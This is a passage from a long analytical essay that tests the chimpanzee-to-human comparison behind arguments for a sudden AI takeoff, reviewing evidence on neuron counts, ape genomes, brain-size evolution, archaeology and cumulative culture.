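By the same rule, gorillas have about three times as many neurons as baboons, yet they developed nothing like a civilisation. Anyone making the argument from apes therefore has to explain why another tripling, in humans, did so much more. Herculano-Houzel suggests that ability may grow exponentially with the number of neurons, because they work in combination, and that there may be thresholds beyond which a brain can process information in new ways. Measurements confirming this would support Yudkowsky's claim about thresholds, but nobody has made them, and she offers the idea as a conjecture.

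### The elephant

An African elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a human's. Before anyone had counted its neurons, Herculano-Houzel calculated that it would have 23 billion if elephants followed the rodent scaling rule and 241 billion if they followed the primate one. She thought the lower figure more likely and expected humans to have more neurons than any other animal.

Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an elephant's brain, three times the human total. But 97.5 per cent of them were in the cerebellum, which had 45 neurons for every one in the cortex, compared with about four in other mammals. The extra neurons may help control the trunk or process the very low sounds elephants use to communicate. The elephant's cortex weighs more than twice as much as a human's but has about a third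 as many neurons, 5.6 billion.

The number of neurons in the whole brain is clearly a poor guide to which species will develop advanced technology. Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues had previously proposed that the neurons of the cortex and cerebellum together best predict cognitive ability. After counting an elephant's neurons, they emphasized the cortex alone. This revision is reasonable, but they made it after seeing the result from a single elephant. Elephants still rank below humans in cortical neurons whichever human count is used. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies of the human cortex with averages of 10, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons, and even the lowest is nearly double the elephant's figure.

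Whales are a harder case because estimates of their cortical neurons conflict. Slice-based estimates give some whales more cortical neurons than humans have, while extrapolating from soup counts in related land mammals gives a few billion at most. To address this conflict, Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) applied the soup method directly to a whale in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*. If the slice-based figures were right, having many cortical neurons would not be enough for a species to develop technology.

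It is unclear whether more neurons mean a better mind, even within a species. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* notes that researchers have found this link in guppies bred for different brain sizes but not in laboratory mice, and that the evidence is ambiguous even for primates, the most studied group. Elephants also lack hands and a human childhood of learning from others, so we can't confidently attribute their lack of technology to their neurons.

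### Size or algorithms

Yudkowsky's "four times" is close to the ratio of brain weights, roughly 1,500 grams to 400. The ratio of neurons is closer to three, and in the cortex it is lower still. Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016) reports 16 billion cortical neurons for humans and 6 to 7 billion for chimpanzees. Whether the ratio is three or four doesn't affect Yudkowsky's 2013 argument, which attributed most of the human advantage to better algorithms. Herculano-Houzel, by contrast, thinks the number of neurons might account for the advantage by itself, though she accepts that the arrangement of the brain's parts contributes.

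Fossils give Yudkowsky's older view some support. *Homo floresiensis*, a metre-tall species from the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain of about 430 cm³, no larger than a great ape's. Yet *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* credits it with sophisticated stone tools between 100,000 and 50,000 years ago. If that is right, something other than volume separated its mind from a chimpanzee's. *Homo naledi*, a southern African species with a brain of 465 to 610 cm³, lived at the same time as the Neanderthals, so a large brain was not necessary for survival on the human line.

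Anatomists have also looked for parts of the brain that grew out of proportion, and the obvious candidate is the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers in the human cerebral and cerebellar* reports that it makes up nearly 30 per cent of the neocortex in humans and 17 per cent in chimpanzees, and cites the early anatomist Korbinian Brodmann for the figures. But the soup counts show no disproportionate number of prefrontal neurons in humans. Part of the disagreement is about what to measure, since a region can gain volume or connections without gaining a larger share of the neurons.

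Muehlhauser asked Herculano-Houzel about a related analysis by Jeroen Smaers and Christophe Soligo of how the sizes of brain structures vary among primates. The pattern most closely tied to overall brain size accounted for only 25.8 per cent of the variation, and the rest reflected particular structures growing or shrinking independently. She saw no conflict, because each structure can follow the same rule relating its mass to its number of neurons while the proportions between structures change. *Comparative analysis of the cellular landscape in mammalian striatum* finds that neurons make up similar shares of the cells in humans and chimpanzees in the striatum, a region deeper in the brain involved in movement and habit, but larger shares in monkeys.

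If neuron count explains most of the difference in ability between chimpanzees and humans, the change in the brain was small in the sense that the number of neurons roughly tripled while the basic plan stayed the same. If algorithms explain most of it, the size of the change can't be judged from the ratio of brain sizes. Nobody can yet determine which algorithms either brain runs, and two brains that look alike from the outside could differ extensively in their wiring.

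Getting enough food may also have been a larger obstacle than design. A billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day in any species, so a human brain needs roughly 516. Herculano-Houzel's chapter estimates that going from an orangutan-sized brain to a modern human one required an additional 360 kilocalories a day, which great apes probably could not find by foraging. She argues that cooking removed this limit because cooked food provides more energy in less time. If she is right, premise 1 is easier to believe, since primates already had a brain design that worked at a larger size. The timing of the brain's growth would also reflect the history of cooking as much as the difficulty of making a better mind.

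### Why 98 per cent says so little

The best-known evidence that humans changed only a little is that they share 98 to 99 per cent of their DNA with chimpanzees. Geneticists get this figure by lining up matching stretches of the two genomes and counting the letters that differ, which are about 1.4 per cent of the total. Each genome is about three billion letters long, so there are some 44 million differences, or about 22 million in each lineage since the split.

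Most of the genetic differences between humans and chimpanzees have no effect. They became common by chance, in stretches of DNA where the exact sequence hardly matters. A few have large effects because they alter a protein or change when and where a gene is active. The percentage difference between the genomes counts both kinds equally, so it mainly measures how long ago the two species separated. We can't infer from it how many changes affected the brain, let alone how hard those changes were to evolve.

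It also leaves out all the DNA that doesn't line up between genomes. Earlier ape genomes had gaps where the DNA is repetitive, and researchers had assembled some of these genomes using the human genome as a guide, which made the apes look more human than they are. Yoo and colleagues fixed most of these problems in 2025 with essentially complete genomes for six ape species. When they compared the apes with one another and with humans, between 12.5 and 27.3 per cent of an ape genome did not align one-to-one with another. These unmatched stretches affected 5 to 15 times as much DNA as the single-letter differences did.

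Some writers repeat the original mistake in the other direction by taking such figures to mean that humans and chimpanzees are not so similar after all. Part of the mismatch arises because software struggles to align repetitive DNA. Much of the rest is DNA that changes quickly but does not help build the body. For instance, chimpanzee chromosomes have large repetitive caps near their tips, which make up 5.4 per cent of the genome according to *Epigenetic and evolutionary features of ape subterminal heterochromatin*. Humans lack these caps, but no one suggests that this explains human intelligence.

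Comparing genes is more useful. The complete ape genomes each contain 22,000 to 24,000 protein-coding genes, and at least 99 per cent of human genes have a counterpart in them. But just over a thousand genes appear to have been gained, duplicated or lost relative to humans. Many of the new genes are in long duplicated segments, which older genome assemblies represented badly. Those segments include several genes found only in humans that are active in the growing brain.

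### Genes that enlarge the cortex

The human-specific gene *ARHGAP11B* shows how a small genetic change can affect a brain's size. It arose after the split from chimpanzees, when part of an older gene was copied. In *Human-specific gene ARHGAP11B promotes basal progenitor amplification and neocortex expansion* (2015), Marta Florio and colleagues put the gene into the brains of mouse embryos. It increased the number of progenitors, the dividing cells that produce neurons, and some of the normally smooth mouse brains began to fold. The team later traced this effect to a change in a single DNA letter, which alters how cells read the copied gene and gives its protein a new ending.

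Mice are distant relatives of humans, so Michael Heide and colleagues (2020) tried the gene in marmosets, which are small monkeys. The fetuses developed a larger and more folded cortex, with more neurons in its upper layers. The researchers ended the pregnancies before birth, partly because they couldn't foresee how the animals would behave. Experiments on organoids, pea-sized pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells, allow chimpanzees and humans to be compared more directly. Jan Fischer and colleagues (2022) found that the gene raised the number of progenitors in chimpanzee organoids, and that blocking its action in human organoids reduced the number to about the chimpanzee level.

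The *NOTCH2NL* genes keep progenitors dividing for longer before they turn into neurons, which produces more neurons. Ian Fiddes and colleagues (2018) showed that adding *NOTCH2NL* delayed this change, while deleting it from human cells made the change happen earlier. The genes lie in an unstable part of chromosome 1. People missing a segment there often have unusually small heads, and people with an extra copy of it often have unusually large ones.

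These experiments are the best evidence for a modest version of premise 1. Evolution could enlarge the cortex by adjusting how long and how often a few cells divide, without inventing new kinds of brain tissue. The experiments provide much less evidence about the mind. When Lei Xing and colleagues (2021) raised mice with *ARHGAP11B* to adulthood, the mice had a larger cortex and did better on a test of flexible memory, but that improvement is a long way from language. Both genes were also present in Neanderthals, so neither can explain anything that happened only in *Homo sapiens*.

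### Did selection favour brain genes?

Extensive selection on brain genes would suggest that many separate improvements contributed to the human mind. In 2004 Steve Dorus and colleagues reported that proteins used in the nervous system had changed faster in primates than in rodents, and fastest on the line leading to humans. Three years later Margaret Bakewell, Peng Shi and Jianzhi Zhang scanned nearly 14,000 genes and found signs of positive selection, or selection for new variants, in 154 genes on the human line and 233 on the chimpanzee line. Brain genes were not especially common among the 154. Chimpanzees have had the larger population for most of their history, and selection works more reliably in large populations, so the higher chimpanzee count doesn't necessarily mean that chimpanzees changed more in ways that matter to them.

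Attempts to explain the evolution of the human brain through individual genes have a poor record. In 2005 Bruce Lahn's group reported that new variants of two genes involved in brain growth, *microcephalin* and *ASPM*, had recently spread through much of humanity under strong selection. Other geneticists replied that population history could produce the same pattern, and later studies found no connection between the variants and intelligence.

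The strongest signs of unusual change are outside genes, in short stretches of DNA that control them. Katherine Pollard and colleagues (2006) looked for DNA that had hardly changed in other animals but had changed quickly in humans. Their most extreme example, active in the developing cortex, has 118 letters. Two of these differ between chimpanzees and chickens, whose ancestors separated about 300 million years ago, and 18 differ between chimpanzees and humans. That looks like selection, although a bias in how cells repair DNA can have a similar effect. Complete genomes are now improving the search. *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes refine the identification of rapidly evolved* aligns 20 genome copies from humans and other apes, so that a letter that varies among living people is no longer mistaken for a difference between species.

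Other apes also show signs of recent selection. Yoo and colleagues found 143 regions in their genomes where a favourable variant seems to have replaced the alternatives, and 86 more where it had partly done so. Scans for such regions work best on single variants with large effects. If human intelligence rose through small shifts in thousands of variants, selection could have been strong overall and still have left few clear marks. The genetic evidence is therefore consistent with either a few powerful changes or many weak ones, and the argument from apes depends on something closer to the first.

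### Steps or slopes

A line of species can evolve larger brains in two ways. Brain size might stay roughly constant within each species and grow in bursts when new species appear, a pattern biologists call *punctuated equilibrium*, which would look like a series of jumps. Or brains might grow gradually within each species over generations.

Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, used 285 skulls covering about seven million years to test whether brains grew gradually within species or in bursts between them. For each skull, they considered the average age of its species and how much older or younger the skull was than that average. If growth came in bursts, later species should have larger brains, but later members of a species should not. Instead, brains grew over time within species, and once the researchers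 allowed for body size, the differences between species showed no separate trend. The number of times a line had split into new species did not help to predict brain size either.

The dates, the species labels and the family tree are all uncertain, so the researchers ran each analysis on 1,000 versions of the data with different plausible values. The weakest point is body size, because 184 of the 285 skulls had no matching body weight and the researchers had to draw one at random from the range for the species. Their results held up when they handled the missing weights in several other ways.

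Brain size grew slowly in *Australopithecus africanus*, faster in later species and fastest in Neanderthals, which counts against a single, constant pressure towards larger brains. Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019), in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, had already found an acceleration in brain evolution using species averages. A model with both acceleration and a steady upward trend fitted their data best, but only slightly better than one with acceleration alone.

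*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* disputes that the growth was steady. It accepts that brains grew from around 350 cm³ to an average of 1,499 cm³ in seven million years, but finds long periods with no change, sometimes in one region and sometimes across the whole Old World. It argues that a process working steadily within species should have left a smoother pattern. Püschel and colleagues test the question more explicitly, but sceptics can fairly reply that a model fitted to a few hundred skulls may show gradual growth where there were really plateaus. The dispute matters less to the argument about AI than one might expect, because even on the stepwise reading, brain volume took several steps and a few million years to triple, and no single known step turned an ape's brain into a human one.

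Neanderthals make it harder to treat brain size as the decisive change. The chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* estimates from skull volumes that they and *Homo heidelbergensis* had 76 to 90 billion neurons, about as many as people have now. Brains grew rapidly in the Neanderthal line as well as in ours, so large brains could evidently evolve more than once. Neanderthals never farmed or built cities, but neither had our own species by the time they disappeared. An observer comparing the two species 60,000 years ago would have had little reason to predict that one of them would soon dominate the planet.

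### Was there a human revolution?

Even if skulls changed gradually, behaviour may have changed suddenly. In Europe, cave paintings, carved figures, ornaments and finely made bone tools appear in what looks like a short time around 45,000 to 40,000 years ago, when *Homo sapiens* replaced the Neanderthals. Many archaeologists concluded that there had been a "human revolution". The archaeologist Richard Klein proposed that a genetic change about 50,000 years ago reorganised the brains of people whose skulls already looked like ours, perhaps making fully modern language possible.

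Klein's account, if right, is almost the ideal case for Yudkowsky's argument, because a change too small to show in the skull would have turned a scarce African ape into a species that spread over most of the world within some tens of thousands of years.

Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks disputed the idea in *The revolution that wasn't* (2000), arguing that the revolution only appeared to happen because researchers had focused on Europe, where modern humans arrived late, after a long history in Africa. In Africa, the supposedly new behaviours appear in different places and at different times over more than 200,000 years. People were making blades and grinding pigment long before 50,000 years ago, and they later added shell-fishing, bone points and ornaments. McBrearty and Brooks concluded that people developed modern behaviours gradually in Africa and then carried them elsewhere. Blombos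 Cave in South Africa has since yielded shell beads and engraved pieces of ochre that are more than 70,000 years old.

Eleanor Scerri and Manuel Will revisited the question in *The revolution that still isn't* (2023), drawing on two more decades of excavation. They too found no moment when the package appeared, and they doubt that there ever was a package. They also reject a steady build-up across the continent. Innovations appeared in one region but not in its neighbours, lasted for a while, and vanished, and there were long periods of little change. Scerri and Will see no sign that a sudden change in the brain caused this pattern. They think people had similar abilities throughout and used them differently, depending largely on how many people there were and how well their groups were connected.

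Genetic evidence is another problem for Klein. By most estimates, some African populations began to separate from the ancestors of everyone else well over 150,000 years ago, and the descendants of both groups have language, art and music. A crucial mutation 50,000 years ago would have had to spread to all of them after that separation began. This could have happened, since the groups continued to mix, but the simpler explanation is that the capacity was already present before they separated.

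The patchy record is also hard to interpret because people can have an ability long before they leave durable evidence of it. Stone tools and beads reflect what people had learned from one another as well as how clever each of them was. If the artefacts appeared long after the ability did, archaeologists can't use them to date a cognitive jump or to rule out an earlier one that left no immediate trace.

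### The same record over different periods

Whether any of this counts as abrupt depends heavily on the starting date. The table reuses the earlier timeline's round dates and volumes, with brain volume taken to have tripled over the past three million years.

| Period considered | How brain volume changes in it | Share of the period since farming began | Share since industry began |
|---|---|---|---|
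| 500 million years, since early vertebrates | triples in the last 0.6% | 0.002% | 0.00005% |
| 6 million years, since the split from chimpanzees | triples in the second half | 0.2% | 0.004% |
| 3 million years | grows throughout, doubling about every 1.9 million years | 0.4% | 0.008% |
| 300,000 years, since early *Homo sapiens* | rises somewhat, then falls back | 4% | 0.08% |
| 12,000 years, since farming | falls slightly, if it changes at all | 100% | 2% |

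The growth of the human brain looks like a vertical line at the right-hand edge of a chart covering 500 million years, but like a slope on a chart covering three million. The average gain was less than a hundredth of a cubic centimetre per generation, so much smaller than the differences between individuals that nobody alive at the time could have noticed it.

By contrast, most of the gain in human power over the world comes at the end of whatever period one considers, however short. That gain came after the brain had stopped growing. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* places the peak in brain size in the late Palaeolithic, before farming, and reports that brains have shrunk since. So the abrupt gain in premise 2 doesn't coincide with the change in premise 1. A defender can reply that farming and industry weren't possible until the brain reached a certain point, which is plausible.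 But then the largest effects came tens or hundreds of thousands of years after the change in the brain, and whatever happened in between was part of the cause.

The argument for a discontinuous takeoff needs the longest period, because only the chart that begins with early vertebrates shows a long, slow trend from which humans depart. On the three-million-year chart, a forecaster who had followed brain volume for the first two million years would have predicted the last million fairly well. She would still have missed farming and industry, which brain measurements would not have helped her predict.

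Choosing the longest period also assumes that a million years of fish evolution counts as much as a million years of hominin evolution, which is fair only if evolution selected for the same thing, about equally strongly, throughout. This assumption matters a lot if the 500 million years are mapped onto the roughly 70 years of AI research. Measured in years, the tripling of the brain corresponds to the last five months. But if half of all selection for better brains came after *Homo erectus*, as Yudkowsky thought possible, then measured by the amount of selection, the period after *Homo erectus* alone would correspond to the last 35 years.

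## Cleverer individuals or accumulated culture

In the long interval between the growth of the human brain and the first farms, people kept learning from one another. Many anthropologists think this learning explains more of humanity's success than individual intelligence does. If they are right, premise 3 is doubtful, because it attributes the gain in human power to better individual minds. Humans would then differ from chimpanzees largely because they inherit the discoveries of thousands of generations, while a chimpanzee has to work out most things for itself.

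### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

The *cultural intelligence hypothesis* is the view that humans outdo other apes mainly because they are better at learning from one another. On this view, children have an early talent for copying people, communicating with them and guessing their intentions, and they use it to acquire nearly everything else that makes adults impressive. The main alternative is that a bigger brain improves memory, learning and planning in general. This alternative predicts that children too young for school should beat apes at everything by similar margins, while the cultural intelligence hypothesis predicts that they should be far ahead in dealing with people but about level in dealing with objects.

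Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested these predictions on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries and care centres in Africa and Indonesia, and the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. Each subject did 16 tasks over several days, taking three to five hours in total. Some tasks involved objects, such as following a hidden treat as cups changed places, or telling from a rattle which cup held food. Others involved people, such as following the experimenter's gaze, or opening a tube after watching her open one.

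| Tasks (percentage correct) | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind (others' gaze and intentions) | 65 | 40 | 36 |

The totals fit the cultural hypothesis well. Chimpanzees even beat the children at raking in food with a stick, by 74 per cent to 23. But the children did better on the three causal tasks in which they had to make a judgement before acting, such as the one with the rattle. Herrmann and colleagues concede that the distinctively human ability might therefore be understanding unseen causes in general, with other people's intentions as a special case.

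About two-thirds of the gap between children and chimpanzees on the social tasks comes from social learning, which was tested in only three trials. According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps*, toddlers copied the experimenter, while apes bit a plastic tube to get at the contents. Herrmann's team later explained that apes are skilled social learners but often prefer to solve a problem in their own way. The gap on these trials therefore reflects how faithfully children copy, not an inability of chimpanzees to learn by watching.

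Other primatologists objected to the comparison itself. *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes* (de Waal, Boesch and Horner, 2008) pointed out that the children sat with a parent, heard spoken instructions and were tested by a member of their own species, while the apes were alone, confined and tested by a human. Herrmann's team replied that most of these differences should have hurt the apes on the physical tasks too. They added that the children were shyer with strangers than the apes, and that the one study to compare human and ape demonstrators had found no difference in how well apes learned.

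The difference in upbringing is harder to dismiss. The children had spent their lives among people who point at things and hand things over, and *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (Leavens, Bard and Hopkins, 2017) argues that most of the apes had not. In an earlier study of whether apes understand pointing, the only two apes with a comparable upbringing did about as well as the children. Tomasello and Call (2008) defended comparisons between apes and children partly by citing evidence that apes raised by humans have more cognitive skills than wild apes, but that evidence also suggests that experience matters.

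The more serious problem for premise 3 is that the tests barely distinguish between species that ought to differ. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer gave the same tasks to 18 macaques and baboons, which scored about as well as the great apes (*Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, 2012). Pika, Sima and colleagues, including Herrmann, found that eight hand-raised ravens matched adult apes on most of an adapted version (*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, 2020). If the tests can't separate a monkey or a raven from a chimpanzee, a tie between toddlers and chimpanzees on the physical tasks is poor evidence that their minds are equally good with objects.

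A two-year-old who matches a ten-year-old chimpanzee still has most of her development ahead of her, and Herrmann's experiment doesn't show how much of the later improvement comes from culture and how much from a maturing brain. The experiment is good evidence that human children copy others unusually faithfully, but not that this is their only advantage.

### Stranded explorers and lost kayaks

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses evidence from adults instead in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). If individual intelligence were what allowed humans to live almost everywhere, intelligent adults should be able to work out how to survive in an unfamiliar place, but European explorers often couldn't. Robert Burke set out to cross Australia in 1860. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, citing a paper by Henrich and Richard McElreath, recounts that neither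 advanced equipment nor long exposure to the desert helped his expedition. Burke and his companion William Wills died beside a creek where the Yandruwandha people found enough to eat. The Yandruwandha made flour from a fern called nardoo. The explorers copied only part of the preparation, and the steps they left out may have removed a substance that destroys vitamin B1.

Working things out for oneself can even be dangerous. Bitter manioc, a root that many people in the tropics live on, contains cyanide. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* takes this example from Henrich and explains that thorough soaking and toasting make the root edible, but that amounts of cyanide too small to taste do serious harm over the years. A clever cook who dropped the steps that seemed pointless would notice nothing wrong for a long time, and would be in more danger than one who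 copied her mother exactly.

Groups can also lose what they know. Henrich's best example is the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland, who lost many of their older members to an epidemic in the 1820s. The survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks, bows or fishing spears, and went without them for some forty years until Inuit from Baffin Island taught them again. The group became less capable and then recovered without any change in its members' brains.

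So people with the same brains can differ enormously in what they can do, which is a strong reason not to infer the quality of an individual mind from the achievements of its species. But all of Henrich's cases compare humans with humans. A chimpanzee that grew up among the Yandruwandha would not have learned to make nardoo flour either, because making it took both the knowledge and a mind able to absorb it.

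### What chimpanzees can copy

Many animals have culture, in the sense that members of a group learn behaviour from one another. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* distinguishes this from *cumulative culture*, in which a group builds on earlier innovations until no individual could have invented the result alone. Some researchers argue that apes have no cumulative culture because they never copy techniques. On their account, a chimpanzee that sees another ape cracking nuts turns its attention to nuts and stones, then reinvents the technique itself. If so, chimpanzee traditions can't include anything that a single chimpanzee couldn't invent.

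van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tested this at a sanctuary in Zambia with a box that worked like a vending machine. A chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open while putting the ball in, and push the drawer shut to release some food. The researchers left the box and plenty of balls with two groups, 66 chimpanzees in all, for three months, and not one chimpanzee worked it out. They then trained one female in each group. Over the next 39 two-hour sessions per group, 14 others learned the trick, each after watching it at least nine times, and the order in which they learned fitted the record of who had watched whom.

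The result is strong evidence that chimpanzees can copy a skill that is at least very hard for them to invent, though three months of failure can't prove that no chimpanzee would ever have invented the sequence. They don't copy reliably, since 50 of the 64 untrained chimpanzees never learned the skill, including one that had watched 289 successes.

A skill that lasts does not necessarily improve, either. Chimpanzees have been cracking nuts with stone hammers for over 4,000 years, according to *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* (2025). The paper's more suggestive evidence of improvement comes from bighorn sheep. After people had wiped out some herds, conservationists brought in sheep from elsewhere. These sheep didn't migrate at first, but over decades and generations they migrated farther and became better at reaching fresh grazing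 higher up. *The growing methodological toolkit* calls such evidence tentative.

Young apes also get little help with learning. *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* (2025) reports little evidence that apes teach. Adults mostly just tolerate youngsters who watch them. *Atypical tool and object use in wild immature chimpanzees reveals developmental pathways* (2025) suggests that the remaining difference may be that humans copy more exactly and invent and spread new behaviour far more often.

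### When knowledge began to pile up

Stone tools provide a rough date for the change in the human line. *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity* (Paige and Perreault, 2024) counts the steps needed to make them. The sample covered 62 ways of making tools from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert (*A critical boom in technology traced back*). Paige and Perreault estimated what is possible without cumulative culture by counting the steps in tools made by chimpanzees and other primates, by people with no training, and by striking stones at random. This baseline ran from one step to six.

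According to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024), hominin toolmaking stayed within the baseline until about 1.8 million years ago. From then until about 600,000 years ago, it took four to seven steps, barely above the baseline. The range then widened quickly to between five and 18 steps. This timing is consistent with Herrmann and colleagues' guess that *Homo erectus* had not yet developed the crucial social skills one to two million years ago. It also fits *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, which places the earliest evidence between 750,000 and 125,000 years ago. By then, people were fixing stone points to wooden handles with adhesive, which is very hard to learn just by watching.

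Hominins had been passing on simpler skills for much longer. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no gap in the early African record long enough to suggest that hominins had forgotten how to make stone tools. They seem to have passed on the knowledge of how to strike a flake for over a million years while adding little to it.

A count of steps is an imperfect measure of accumulation. *Complexity and technological evolution* (2017) questions whether researchers have established that technology becomes more complex as it accumulates, and some inventions are improvements because they are simpler. Most tools of wood and fibre have rotted away, so the change could have begun earlier than stone tools suggest.

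If the date is roughly right, much of the evolutionary growth in hominin brains had already happened when knowledge began to accumulate about 600,000 years ago. Farming began almost 590,000 years later. So even if hominins crossed a threshold when their culture became cumulative, their power then grew far more slowly than in the AI takeoffs people worry about.

### How copying could create a threshold

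A small improvement in individual minds might still make a large difference to what a group can accumulate. Suppose someone invents a skill, and in each generation one learner tries to copy it and succeeds with probability p. The chain ends with the first failure. The expected number of people who ever have the skill, including the inventor, is

1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1/(1 − p).

If each generation succeeds in copying a skill 90 per cent of the time, the skill lasts ten generations on average. At 95 per cent it lasts twenty, and at 99 per cent a hundred. Improving from 10 to 15 per cent, also a five-point gain, makes the skill last only 6 per cent longer. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo uses the step from 90 to 95 per cent, drawing on work by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland, to argue that culture becomes abruptly more useful as a species' other skills reduce its copying errors.

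The formula describes a curve that steepens but has no threshold. A threshold appears if learners also improve what they copy. Suppose each learner has an 8 per cent chance of adding an improvement, and a copying failure loses only the latest one. At 90 per cent accuracy, losses outnumber gains, and the skill never gets far beyond what one person could invent. At 95 per cent, it gains about three improvements every hundred generations, indefinitely. A modest difference in memory or attention could therefore determine whether a species stagnates or eventually accumulates enough knowledge to build rockets.

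A larger group can keep a skill alive even if its members often fail to learn it. If five people try to learn a skill and each has an even chance of succeeding, at least one will succeed 97 per cent of the time. This may be why small, isolated groups lose technologies like the kayak, and why a species with larger groups could accumulate more culture without being any cleverer.

But crossing this kind of threshold would have little immediate effect. In the example, the rate of gain is zero at the threshold of 92 per cent accuracy and rises smoothly above it. Even at 95 per cent, with 25-year generations, three improvements take 2,500 years. The example shows how a small change in minds could eventually have enormous consequences, but not why they would arrive suddenly.

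In a more abrupt version, unused ability had built up beforehand, which writers on AI call an *overhang*. Hominins might have evolved better memory, planning and dexterity for foraging, while much of what their brains could have learned remained out of reach because each individual had to start almost from nothing. Once copying became reliable, they could quickly put the spare ability to use. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* (2026) offers a reason for the delay. It finds that populations that know little can't support reliable social learning, because nobody's behaviour is a good enough guide to follow. A species could therefore have all the abilities needed to learn from others and still not evolve the habit until its members knew enough. Ngo draws a similar lesson for AI, although he thinks it slightly more likely that apes lack culture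 because evolution wasn't selecting for it.

The overhang version needs individual ability to have advanced well ahead of social learning, but the two may have evolved together. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems et al., 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans with Bornean ones, which are closely related but more solitary in the wild. In zoos, where conditions were similar for both, the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. This is expected if animals with more chances to learn from others also evolve to learn better on their own. A comparison of two species can't rule out other explanations, but if this one is right, less individual ability would have gone unused.

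### A gain that can happen only once

If culture accounts for most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees, an objector can argue that learning to accumulate knowledge happens only once. Humans have already done it, so AI couldn't gain the same advantage over humans by doing it again.

Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), calls the human advantage a "zero-to-one difference" that lies in symbolic language and in technology that builds on earlier technology. People have gone from having no physics to predicting the motions of the planets with great accuracy. An AI could improve the predictions, but it couldn't repeat that first step. Vinding also stresses that this step separates today's humans from early humans more than it separates early humans from chimpanzees, and that it happened through exchanges between brains. He concludes that people who attribute it to changes in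 individual brains will expect far too much from a comparable improvement in one machine.

Vinding is right about where most of the gain came from, but "zero-to-one" overstates how sharp it was. The Zambian chimpanzees were not quite at zero, and by his own account the human part of the leap was gradual and has sped up in recent centuries. This long rise from a very low start gives no particular reason to think it is nearly over.

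Vinding uses chess to argue that human ability covers a surprisingly wide range. On the usual rating scale, a beginner has about 300 points, the best human rating ever is 2882, and estimates put the best possible play at around 3600. The gap between a beginner and the champion is thus much larger than the gap between the champion and perfect play. But chess is a small game with a fixed best result, and nobody knows of a comparable ceiling for science or engineering. Vinding also cautions that chess doesn't reflect all the abilities that matter.

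Other critics of the chimpanzee comparison add that language models never faced the obstacle that held chimpanzees back. Chimpanzees had almost no culture to learn from, so they gained little by becoming better learners, and because they remained poor learners, no culture formed. This cycle lasted for millions of years, and escaping it could look like a leap. Language models train on human writing from the start, so they benefit immediately from every improvement in their ability to use it.

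A participant in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online discussion of the analogy, describes the same fact as a "culture overhang". A large store of knowledge had built up on the internet before any machine could absorb it, and the same program in 1950 would have had little to learn from. Hominins had no such store and had to produce their culture as they went. The language-model argument is therefore a good reason not to expect AI to repeat the particular leap that humans made. It is a weaker reason to expect smooth progress in general, because a model might absorb everything people have written long before it can combine what it has absorbed well enough to do something new.

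Another participant argues that one either accumulates culture or doesn't, so AI could differ from humans only in speed. This is a large concession about takeoff, because an AI that accumulated a century's knowledge in a month would transform the world, though the change wouldn't necessarily be discontinuous.

### How far over the threshold?

Yudkowsky had already worked through the one-time-gain objection in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, as a series of replies and counter-replies. He starts by conceding that better brains don't explain all of human success, since humans also far outnumber chimpanzees and communicate far better. Credit for an achievement such as nuclear weapons has to be divided among population size, writing and better brains, with no part counted twice.

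His first reply is that culture and individual ability depend on each other. Even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from one brain to another, they would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years. This is the most secure step in the argument. Burke's death shows how little a human brain can do without the right knowledge, and the chimpanzee that watched 289 demonstrations shows that exposure to knowledge isn't enough either. But if culture and ability depend on each other, neither defenders of premise 3 nor its critics can attribute the whole difference between the species to one cause.

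The objector can accept all of this and say that speech and writing still changed how knowledge accumulates, because what people learned no longer died with them. If that was a threshold, humans have crossed it. Yudkowsky answers that they may be only 1 per cent of the way across, rather than 99 per cent. People pass on their skills slowly and incompletely, whereas AIs might copy theirs directly, like thousands of Einsteins who could read one another's minds.

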